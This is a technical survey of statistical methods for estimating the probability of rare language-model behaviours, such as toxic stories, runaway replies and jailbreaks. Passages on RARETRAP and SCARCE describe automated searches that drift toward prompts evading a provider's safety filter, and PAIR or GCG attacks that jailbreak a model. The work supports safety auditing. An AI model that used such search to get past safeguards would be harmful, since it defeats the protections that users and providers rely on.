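For large $N$, the variance of the weighted ensemble estimate is approximately $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ depends on the bins, the checkpoints and the allocation of particles. For direct sampling it is $p(S)(1-p(S))/N$, so the weighted ensemble needs fewer responses for the same error exactly when

$$\sigma^2 < p(S)\,(1-p(S)),$$

and the right side divided by the left is the number of direct samples that each particle is worth. Nothing guarantees that this number exceeds 1. In Liu and colleagues' tests on short stories, random bins fell below it for every prompt.

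The comparison counts responses, so it leaves out the computation needed to score or cluster prefixes at every checkpoint. The proof also assumes the bins at each checkpoint are fixed in advance. In practice, Liu and colleagues use some bins that depend on the particles in the run, and they treat the formula for $\sigma^2$ as an approximation and a diagnostic.

The diagnostic can also mislead when a run has no hits. Estimating how much each checkpoint adds to the variance requires the value of each prefix. Liu and colleagues estimate this value by dividing the total weight of the hits among the prefix's descendants by the prefix's own weight. The estimate is correct on average, but in a run with no hits it is zero for every prefix, which makes the estimated variance zero too. The random bins had an estimated variance of zero at every checkpoint for this reason, and Liu and colleagues warn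 against reading this as a sign of low variance.

### Choosing what to sort by

As with the score in multi-level splitting, it is best to sort prefixes by their value $V$, but any rule that groups prefixes with similar values will do. The score that defines the event, such as a classifier's toxicity rating, may work poorly early in a response because it rates only the text written so far, and the first few words may contain no sign of what is coming.

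In one run from the paper by Liu and colleagues, early scores were a poor guide to the final score. The model was continuing the words "Once upon a time, there was a", and a response counted as toxic if it scored at least 7. A story about a stubborn donkey scored −1.19 after four tokens and −4.13 after eight, so it seemed to be moving away from the threshold. At token 12 it scored 0.68, while two versions of a story about a mouse scored 1.36 and 1.02. By token 16 the donkey story had reached 6.33. The algorithm split it, and both copies finished above 7, while the surviving mouse story ended at 1.53. A method that kept only the highest scorers at token 12 could easily have discarded the donkey story.

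Early in a response, Liu and colleagues therefore sort prefixes into bins by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Other researchers had found that these can predict properties of the finished response, including whether it will be safe, after only a few tokens. In the version that proved most reliable, the algorithm averages the activations of the model's final layer over the tokens generated so far. It scales this average to length 1 and reduces it to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prefixes differ most. It then groups the prefixes into 12 clusters, which serve as the bins, using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.

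Later in the response, the algorithm switches to the score, usually at token 8 or 12 of 20 in the story experiments and at token 96 of 256 in the experiments with harmful requests. The boundaries between score bins lie at the median, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th and so on, each halving the remaining upper tail. A few fixed boundaries nearer the threshold separate the highest-scoring prefixes when the percentiles do not reach that far.

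The clustering separates prefixes by whatever varies most in the activations, without using any information about the event. That variation could reflect the subject of the story as easily as the danger in it. The algorithm gives every occupied bin the same number of particles, so it doesn't favour clusters that look dangerous. In the early stage, it keeps unusual openings of every kind, which helps only if the rare behaviour tends to begin with one of them. Even in the score bins near the threshold, prefixes get extra copies only because so few reach those bins.

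Companies that sell access to a model often don't let users read its activations. Without them, the user can sort by the score throughout, or cluster the prefixes with a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors that reflect its meaning. Either choice keeps the estimate unbiased but probably increases its variance. Liu and colleagues suggest the embedding model as future work.

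### Reusing a run when the definition changes

After a run, an auditor may want to change the definition of harmful output by lowering the score threshold or counting a new category of response. With a weighted ensemble, the auditor can grade the stored responses again under the new definition and add up the weights of the responses that count as hits. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any event, including one wider than the original. Bins that suit the new event badly affect only the variance. The final survivors of multi-level splitting, by themselves, can only provide estimates for narrower events.

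The proof covers events chosen independently of the run. If the auditor reads the stored responses, finds some heavily weighted ones objectionable and widens the definition to include them, the new estimate will tend to be too high. Applying the wider definition to a fresh run avoids this problem.

Importance sampling has more trouble with a wider event. Suppose the original event $S$ consists of responses that score at least 5, and the new event $S'$ of those that score at least 4. The ideal proposal for $S$ is its behaviour posterior, which never produces a response scoring below 5, so reweighting its samples cannot recover the responses that $S'$ adds. Every sample has weight $p(S)$ and counts as a hit under both definitions, so the estimate of $p(S')$ is still $p(S)$, however much larger $p(S')$ may be.

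A real proposal is not ideal and usually gives the new region some probability, $\eta$. If the new region makes up a fraction $\rho$ of $p(S')$, Liu and colleagues show that $n$ reused samples give a relative variance of at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta}-1\right).$$

Suppose that half of the wider event is new and the old proposal reaches the new half once in 10,000 samples. The auditor then needs at least 250,000 samples for a relative error of ten per cent. With 4,000 samples, two runs in three contain nothing from the new region, and their estimates will typically be about half the true probability. The better the proposal fits the old event, the smaller $\eta$ tends to be. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two proposal-based methods lost accuracy faster than the weighted ensemble as the threshold fell. The auditor can fix this by training a new proposal for the wider event,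 but then has to generate new samples.

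## Searching whole prompts, activations and responses with Markov chain moves

A finished response has no tokens left to generate, so splitting can make its copies differ only through Markov chain moves, as subset simulation does. The same is true of prompts when the model always chooses the most probable token. If the best of a thousand random prompts scores 6, repeated copying and dropping without these moves will eventually fill the population with copies of that prompt, and the highest score will still be 6.

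### The Metropolis rule

Let $\pi_i$ be the base distribution restricted to sequences that score at least $a_i$, so that $\pi_i(y)$ is proportional to $p(y)$ above the level and zero below it. Starting from each copy, the algorithm runs a Markov chain, a random walk whose next step depends only on its current position. The usual recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current sequence $y$, it draws a candidate $y'$ from a move distribution $g(y' \mid y)$, for example by replacing one random token. It rejects the candidate if its score is below $a_i$, and otherwise accepts it with probability

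$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')\,g(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,g(y' \mid y)}\right).$$

After a rejection, the particle stays where it is. Only a ratio of probabilities appears in the rule, so the unknown $p(S_i)$ cancels.

This preserves $\pi_i$ because any two sequences $y$ and $y'$ above the level exchange equal amounts of probability. The chance of being at $y$ and moving to $y'$ is $\pi_i(y)\,g(y' \mid y)$ times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of $\pi_i(y)\,g(y' \mid y)$ and $\pi_i(y')\,g(y \mid y')$, which stays the same when we swap $y$ and $y'$.

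A chain that rejects every candidate also preserves $\pi_i$, but it leaves all the copies identical. To restore variety, the chain has to accept candidates fairly often, and the accepted ones have to differ enough to reach new scores. This is hard with text, because the smallest change is a whole token, and every later token's probability depends on it. Suppose replacing a word makes each of the next twenty tokens half as likely. The ratio is then about one in a million, and the chain will practically never accept the replacement. A synonym is more likely to be accepted but may not change the score. Single replacements can take the chain from one kind of high-scoring response to another only if every intermediate text is plausible and above the level, and such a path may not exist.

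Several methods avoid the problem by moving a vector of real numbers instead of the text. This allows small steps, but the resulting probability is calculated under a distribution over those vectors, which may differ from the distribution the user cares about.

### A benchmark with known answers

The experiments by Wu and Hilton became the standard test for such methods. They avoided the fluency problem by using prompts with independent tokens, so replacing one token changes only one factor of the prompt's probability. Each of their eight prompt distributions produces strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or Spanish words in random order. The event occurs when a particular target token is the model's most probable next token.

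Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling almost always estimates the probability as zero.

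Two of their four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the target's probability. It estimates each token's effect from gradients and adjusts each position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target has the highest logit only if the last two tokens of the prompt match.

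Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. Its proposal is $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T}$, where $M(x)$ is the target's logit on the whole prompt $x$ and $T$ sets how strongly $q$ favours high logits. To sample from $q$, a Markov chain repeatedly picks a random position, uses the gradient there to choose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis rule. MHIS runs 32 long random walks, without levels or copying. The importance weights depend on the constant that makes $q$ sum to 1. Wu and Hilton estimate this constant from the same samples, so the result is not exactly unbiased.

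The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples without finding a prompt that triggers the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then computes the probability that the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Its estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. If the two parts were independent and contributed equally, estimating the probability of a $10^{-8}$ event would take only about 10,000 samples.

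Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat{p} - \ln(p/\hat{p}) - 1$. This loss depends only on the ratio $p/\hat{p}$, so the same relative error counts equally at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, using the best constant guess in place of direct sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
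|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best average loss, 1.48, corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The ranking also depends on the prompt distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of only 0.55 on one distribution but 2.19 on the Spanish one, where QLD did better with 1.77.

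When Wu and Hilton used many more samples for QLD, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance sampling methods. Error from sampling noise would have kept shrinking, so the remaining error must come from treating the two parts of the activation vector as independent.

### Splitting on activations

In 2019, Webb and colleagues combined adaptive multilevel splitting with Metropolis moves to measure the robustness of image classifiers. An image can change by a tiny amount, so a plain random walk was enough to separate the copies made by splitting. Parulekar and Liu applied the idea to language models by splitting on the final layer's activations, a method they call Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

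They first run the model on ordinary prompts from Wu and Hilton's distributions and record the activation vectors. They rescale these so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and fit a smooth density $\pi(u)$ to the rescaled vectors $u$. Splitting then starts from random draws from $\pi$. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event begins at zero. After each level, every copy makes a series of moves of the form

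$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $h$ sets the step size. The gradient term pulls the vector towards typical activations, while the algorithm rejects any move that falls below the current level. The Metropolis rule, with $\pi$ in place of $p$, corrects for the remaining imbalance. During a warm-up, the algorithm adjusts $h$ until it accepts about 57 per cent of the moves, then freezes it. In tuning tests, a random walk without the gradient typically had about twice the loss, despite making twice as many moves.

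The estimated probability is under the fitted density $\pi$, so it matches the benchmark's probability only if $\pi$ is accurate far from typical activations, where the fit has almost no data. For example, the probability of a value at least six standard deviations above the mean is $10^{-9}$ under a Gaussian but about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. Language model activations are known to take extreme values, so Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution for each coordinate. Gaussian versions typically had five times the loss in tuning.

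The Student-t fit is also sometimes inaccurate. On the hexadecimal prompts, GA-AMLS greatly underestimated some probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu traced the errors to the tails of the fitted density rather than to chains that moved too slowly. The density treats the coordinates as independent, although rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, so it can miss extreme values that tend to occur together. Some of the vectors that the algorithm finds may also not correspond to any prompt a user could enter, but their probability still counts towards the estimate.

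### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing GA-AMLS with the earlier methods required a new loss. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this by transforming each method's estimates $\hat{p}$ to $a\hat{p}^c + b$, but they fitted the constants to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model doesn't know.

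Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss is finite at zero. Leaving out an optional extra weight for rarer events, it is

$$L(p, \hat{p}) = p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon > 0$. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who is unsure whether an event will happen gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the honest probability. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of $\hat{p}$ to $p$. The user chooses $\alpha$ to set the relative cost of the two kinds of error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both cost about 3.0. At $\alpha = 2$, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the low estimate costs 6.7 and the high one only 1.4.

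The best method depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD's estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it under a loss that mainly penalizes low estimates. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the true values but vary more from token to token.

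The reference values are uncertain too. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its reference value has a relative error of 48 per cent. This is small compared with the errors of the estimators, which typically scatter by between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude across tokens.

### Building prompts from random numbers

A method that needs activations cannot test a model behind a commercial interface. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RARETRAP that needs only the model's replies. It starts from a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard Gaussian numbers and turns it into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the embeddings of a second language model, the surrogate. An embedding is the vector that a model uses to represent a token. For position $\ell$ of the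 prompt, RARETRAP computes the point

$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell\, z$$

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, $Q$ is a random matrix that carries the 200 numbers into the embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is a random rotation for each position. Eshra and colleagues draw these matrices once and then keep them fixed.

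The rest is subset simulation on $z$, which doesn't require the probability of any text. It uses a thousand particles, and each level keeps the top tenth. A move adds a small random amount to each of the 200 numbers in $z$ and accepts or rejects each change using the Gaussian density. The algorithm then builds the new prompt, queries the model, and returns to the old $z$ if the reply scores below the current level.

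Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that repeat the same phrases almost without end. Their method first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 trigger the behaviour, which happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token reply ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1.0 for Phi-4-reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ after 3,700 queries. The same number of direct samples would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 0.013, and in nearly all of its overlong replies, hidden reasoning used the whole token budget, so the user would have seen no text.

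These probabilities are for prompts made by the random map, which does nothing to make neighbouring tokens form a sentence. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution, sometimes drastically. The estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 0.545 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B, nearly sixty times lower. Prompt length also affects the estimate, which for Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B again as the surrogate, fell from 0.010 at 20 tokens to 0.00086 at 80. Models can still be compared fairly on the same odd prompts if the surrogate and length are fixed. A run can also measure the effect of a provider's safety filter. Claude's filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts but only about 30 per cent at the fourth level, because the algorithm had moved towards prompts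 that got through.

Eshra and colleagues checked five runs in each of four settings against direct sampling, and the averages fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that this check covers.

They also do not correct for ties, which are common here because many values of $z$ give the same prompt and different replies can have the same length. In one run on Qwen3-14B, which used 100 Gaussian numbers instead of 200, two successive levels had the same threshold of 275 tokens. RARETRAP's formula multiplies by 0.1 at every level, but a level that leaves the threshold unchanged should contribute a factor of 1, so the estimate would be ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that run.

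### Levels from embeddings

RARETRAP uses length and repetition as scores, and both come in degrees. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, has no such obvious measure of progress. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) score a response by where its embedding lies relative to those of known failures and normal responses. They call such a score a ruler. One ruler is the distance to the centre of the failures, and another is the position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Once the ruler is fixed, the method sets the levels from the particles' scores, as in ordinary subset simulation.

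Wang and colleagues first tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier, estimating how often random changes to an image alter its classification. The average probability over 100 images was 0.0040. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.0096. However, direct sampling can easily measure a probability of 0.4 per cent.

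For jailbreaks, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attacked it over 20 turns using PAIR, a method that automatically rewrites a request until it succeeds. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses and also supplied the embeddings. Since the ruler separates jailbreaks from other responses only imperfectly, SCARCE estimates the probability of a stand-in event $A$, a ruler score above some threshold, and then corrects it:

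$$P(\text{jailbreak}) = P(A) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of responses in $A$ that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in $A$. Wang and colleagues measure both on labelled examples.

The resulting probability is for an imagined population of users, of whom a fraction $\eta$ run the PAIR attack and the rest never cause a jailbreak. The attack succeeded in 5 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the turn, and Wang and colleagues multiply this rate by $\eta$. With one attacker per thousand users, this gives a probability between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The event is rare almost entirely because the assumed $\eta$ is small, and an auditor could measure the attack's success rate by counting successes.

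Estimates made with the best ruler, position along the direction of greatest variation, differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the true error could be larger than 2.6 per cent. A distance-based ruler that had been among the best on the digits gave estimates that were off by 57 per cent.

When Wang and colleagues switched to jailbreaks made by a different attack, GCG, the old correction factor left an error of about 42 per cent. Recalculating it for the new attack cut the error to 2.9 per cent, but this requires labelled jailbreaks from the distribution under study. If the precision, the recall and $P(A)$ all come from the same labelled set, the formula returns the proportion of jailbreaks in that set, which could be counted directly.

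Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at every level of a run at once. If the estimated fraction at each level is on average no higher than the true fraction, the chance that the running estimate ever reaches $1/\delta$ times the probability being estimated is at most $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound still allows an estimate nearly twenty times too high, and it does not limit underestimates at any $\delta$.

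### Rewriting the end of a response

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) run the Markov chain on the text itself. They fix the prompt and study the random response, so their probabilities refer to the base model's own distribution. Their move comes from transition path sampling, a method for simulating molecules. It cuts the current response at a random token and lets the base model write a new ending. The new text is fluent because the model wrote it. The Metropolis ratio is simple because the probability of the shared prefix cancels, and the probability of each ending under the base model cancels against the probability of proposing it.

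Instead of raising a level, Dorman and colleagues tilt the distribution towards high scores:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta h(y)}}{Z_\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0$, this distribution is the base model's. Larger values of $\beta$ favour higher scores, and $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For responses of a fixed length, the chain accepts a new ending with probability $\min(1, e^{\beta(h(y') - h(y))})$. It always accepts an ending that raises the score, and with $\beta = 1$ it accepts one that lowers the score by 5 points about 0.7 per cent of the time. Anyone who can get the model to continue a partial response can run this chain without seeing token probabilities.

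To recover ordinary probabilities, Dorman and colleagues run chains at a series of tilts $\beta_k$ and pool all the samples with a method from chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. If run $k$ supplies a fraction $c_k$ of the pool, each response gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_k c_k\, e^{\beta_k h(y)} / Z_{\beta_k}}.$$

This is the importance weight of the base model against the whole mixture of runs, with $p(y)$ cancelled from top and bottom. The average of $w(y)\,e^{\beta_k h(y)}$ over the pool estimates $Z_{\beta_k}$. The weights depend on these constants, so a program solves all the equations together. The estimated probability of an event is the average of $w(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]$. This estimate converges to the true value as the chains get longer, but it is not exactly unbiased for a finite run.

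Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They had the model continue an opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens, and asked how often the result would be very hard to read. They scored difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length. They used ten tilts in each direction, starting each where the previous one ended, and discarded the first tenth of every chain. The chains generated roughly 400 million tokens, about as many as 4.2 million direct samples, and reached responses with probability densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could measure.

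These estimates don't rely on a fitted model of activations or prompts, so the main risk is that a chain has not run long enough. Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from the first half of each chain. In some parts of the tail, the difference was nearly as large as the estimate itself, and they trust those values only to the right order of magnitude.

The chain can also get stuck. Some responses had a very high index and were also quite probable under the model. Once a chain reached one, it rejected almost every new ending because the index dropped so much. Dorman and colleagues therefore capped the index at 15. Many of these extreme responses scored high without being difficult prose. In one, the rhinoceros had a friend called "Trurururu", and the story became the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the index counts as a very long word.

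Tilting needs a score that varies among ordinary responses. If a judge gives 0 to every response outside the event and 1 to every response inside it, the chain accepts every new ending until one produces a response in the event, so it finds its first such response no faster than direct sampling. For behaviours scored this way, Dorman and colleagues suggest substituting a smoother score that correlates with the event, built from expert knowledge or a trained reward model.

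## How twisted sequential Monte Carlo guides and weights partial responses

Splitting and the weighted ensemble take every token from the base model, so they can copy a promising opening only after the model writes one. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can also make such openings more likely. It uses a twist, a function that estimates from a prefix how likely the finished response is to fall in the event. The twist determines which prefixes to copy and, optionally, how to change the odds of the next token. Importance weights correct for the copying and for any change in the odds.

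Sequential Monte Carlo was developed for problems such as tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, where it is called a particle filter. *Twisted particle filters* (2012) describes an early twisted version. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues adapted the twisted version to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024).

### A target that depends on the ending

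The distribution that the algorithm tries to sample from, its target, is the base model multiplied by a function $\phi$ of the finished response:

$$\sigma(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\phi(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,\phi(y)$$

If $\phi(y)$ is 1 for responses in the event and 0 otherwise, the target is the behaviour posterior $p_S$ and $Z$ is $p(S)$. $\phi$ can also be a classifier's probability that the response is toxic, or the exponential of a score, which gives the tilted distribution of Dorman and colleagues. $Z$ is then the average of $\phi$ under the base model. The user can estimate $p(S)$ from such a run by multiplying each finished response's weight by $\mathbf{1}[y \in S]/\phi(y)$, as long as $\phi$ is positive throughout the event. Below, $\phi$ is the 0-or-1 function.

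A language model cannot sample from this target in the usual way, one token at a time, because $\phi$ has no value until the response is finished. Consider a response of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.99 or B with probability 0.01. The event then follows with probability 0.0001 after A and 0.1 after B, so

$$p(S) = 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001099.$$

B contributes 0.001 of this total, so 91 per cent of hits begin with B, even though the base model begins only one in a hundred responses with it. Calculating this share requires the probability of a hit after each possible first token, as well as the first token's own probabilities.

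In general, the fraction of hits that begin with a given prefix is

$$p_S(y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_{1:t})\,V(y_{1:t})}{p(S)},$$

where $V$ is the prefix value. In a tracking problem, a new measurement arrives at every step, and the algorithm can use it immediately to weight the particles. Some particle filters also look a fixed number of measurements ahead, as *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (2015) describes. With a language model, the only evidence arrives with the last token. A twist that looked ten tokens ahead would be the same for every prefix until ten tokens before the end.

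### The algorithm

The twist $\psi_t$ assigns a positive number to every prefix of $t$ tokens, which defines an intermediate target proportional to $p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$. The twists start at $\psi_0 = 1$ and end at $\psi_T = \phi$, so the final target is always correct. With $N$ particles and a proposal $q$ for the next token, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from $q$.
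2. Give each particle the incremental weight
$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}\;\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}.$$
3. Record the average of the $N$ weights.
4. Resample by drawing $N$ times from the particles, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the responses are complete, leaving out the resampling after the last token. Then multiply the recorded averages:

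$$\hat{p}(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)}$$

The first fraction in the weight corrects for drawing the token from $q$ instead of the base model. The second is the factor by which the new token changes the particle's estimated prospects. If $q$ is the base model and the token doubles the twist, the weight is 2, and the particle gets twice as many copies on average as one whose twist stayed the same.

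Let $Z_t$ be the sum of $p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$ over all prefixes of length $t$. Each recorded average estimates the ratio $Z_t/Z_{t-1}$. Multiplying these ratios cancels everything except $Z_T$, which is $p(S)$, much as the survival fractions multiply to $p(S)$ in splitting. Drawing a finished response from the same run in proportion to its final weight also gives an approximate sample from the behaviour posterior.

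Resampling is optional. Without it, each particle keeps the product of its weights. The intermediate twists cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, which leaves $p(y)\,\phi(y)/q(y)$, the ordinary importance weight of a hit. The twist then affects the result only through the proposal, and if the proposal is the base model, the method is direct sampling. But Johansen (2022) points out in *Sequential Monte Carlo and Rare Events* that the variance of such weights often grows exponentially with sequence length, and that resampling limits this growth. Resampling also adds noise, so a common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size falls too low. Between resamplings, each particle's weights multiply, and the algorithm averages the products.

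### Why a poor twist leaves the estimate unbiased

The proof of unbiasedness for splitting used the average value $V$ of the particles, and the proof here uses the average of $V/\psi_t$ instead. The product of this new average and all the weight averages recorded so far has the same expectation throughout the run. That expectation is $p(S)$, because the run starts with empty responses, which have value $p(S)$ and twist 1.

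Suppose the algorithm extends a particle by one token and weights it. The expected product of its weight and its new ratio $V/\psi_t$ is

$$\sum_{y_t} q(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\;\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}\;\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}\;\frac{V(y_{1:t})}{\psi_t(y_{1:t})} = \frac{V(y_{1:t-1})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

Both $q$ and $\psi_t$ cancel, leaving the sum of $p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,V(y_{1:t})$ over the next token, which is the old value $V(y_{1:t-1})$. So extension and weighting together leave the expectation unchanged. Resampling selects particles with large weights more often, which changes the plain average of $V/\psi_t$ into a weighted average. Multiplying by the recorded average weight corrects for this. At the last token, $V$ and $\psi_T$ both equal $\phi$, so their ratio is 1 for every hit, and all other responses have weight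 zero. This leaves only the product of the recorded averages, whose expectation is $p(S)$.

The proof requires only that $\psi_t$ and $q$ be positive for every prefix that can lead to a hit, so the twist need not be accurate. Guarniero, Johansen and Lee (2015), in *The iterated auxiliary particle filter*, proved a corresponding result for particle filters. Zhao and colleagues prove theirs by treating a whole run, including every token and every resampling choice, as a single draw from one very large proposal distribution. The importance weight of that draw is the product of the averages.

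*Monte Carlo twisting for particle filters* (2022) shows that the final estimate remains unbiased even when the algorithm replaces sums in the weights with unbiased random estimates.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) analyses the SPS sampler, which favours responses with a high overall probability, as an approximate form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. SPS estimates the optimal twist by simulation, but only for the $k$ most probable next tokens. This may do little harm when the aim is to find likely answers. A rare-event estimator with the same restriction would miss every hit that includes a token outside the top $k$, and reweighting could not recover those hits.

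### The optimal twist

Any positive twist gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance depends heavily on which one the user chooses. Ideally, at every length, the intermediate target would match the distribution of prefixes among real hits. The intermediate target is proportional to $p(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$, and the distribution among hits is proportional to $p(y_{1:t})\,V(y_{1:t})$. They agree when $\psi_t$ is proportional to $V$, so the optimal twist is the prefix value, which is also the ideal score for splitting. It satisfies the recursion

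$$V(y_{1:t}) = \sum_{y_{t+1}} p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{1:t})\,V(y_{1:t+1}), \qquad V(y_{1:T}) = \phi(y).$$

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the value of each prefix. A program could in principle compute these values exactly by working backwards from the finished responses, but the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the task of estimating such values policy evaluation. The finished response earns a reward $\phi$, and given a prefix, the network predicts the expected reward if the base model writes the rest.

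The twist can be wrong by a constant factor without affecting the estimate, and the factor can differ from one length to the next. Multiplying $\psi_7$ by ten for all prefixes multiplies the seventh average weight by ten and divides the eighth by ten, so the two changes cancel. However, the factor must be the same for all prefixes of a given length, because resampling depends on their relative weights.

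This matters when a network has learned only to correct next-token probabilities. Suppose its output for every possible seventh token is ten times too large after one six-token prefix and correct after another. The factor cancels when the outputs after each prefix are converted into probabilities, so the next-token probabilities are correct. But resampling with these outputs would make ten times too many copies of particles with the first prefix. Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every next-token probability is exactly right. In their experiments, resampling with functions learned this way sometimes gave worse results than not resampling.

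### Drawing tokens with the twist

For a given twist, the proposal that minimises the variance of the next weight is

$$q(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t-1}, v)}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t-1}, u)},$$

where $v$ is the next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues call it the twist-induced proposal. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the twist of the resulting prefix, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The incremental weight becomes

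$$w_t = \frac{\sum_{u} p(u \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t-1}, u)}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})},$$

which is the same whichever token the particle draws. The algorithm can therefore resample before drawing the token, as Guarniero and colleagues do, so that copies of one prefix can differ immediately. The weight measures how far the twist departs from the recursion. If the twist of a prefix equals the average twist one token later, the weight is 1.

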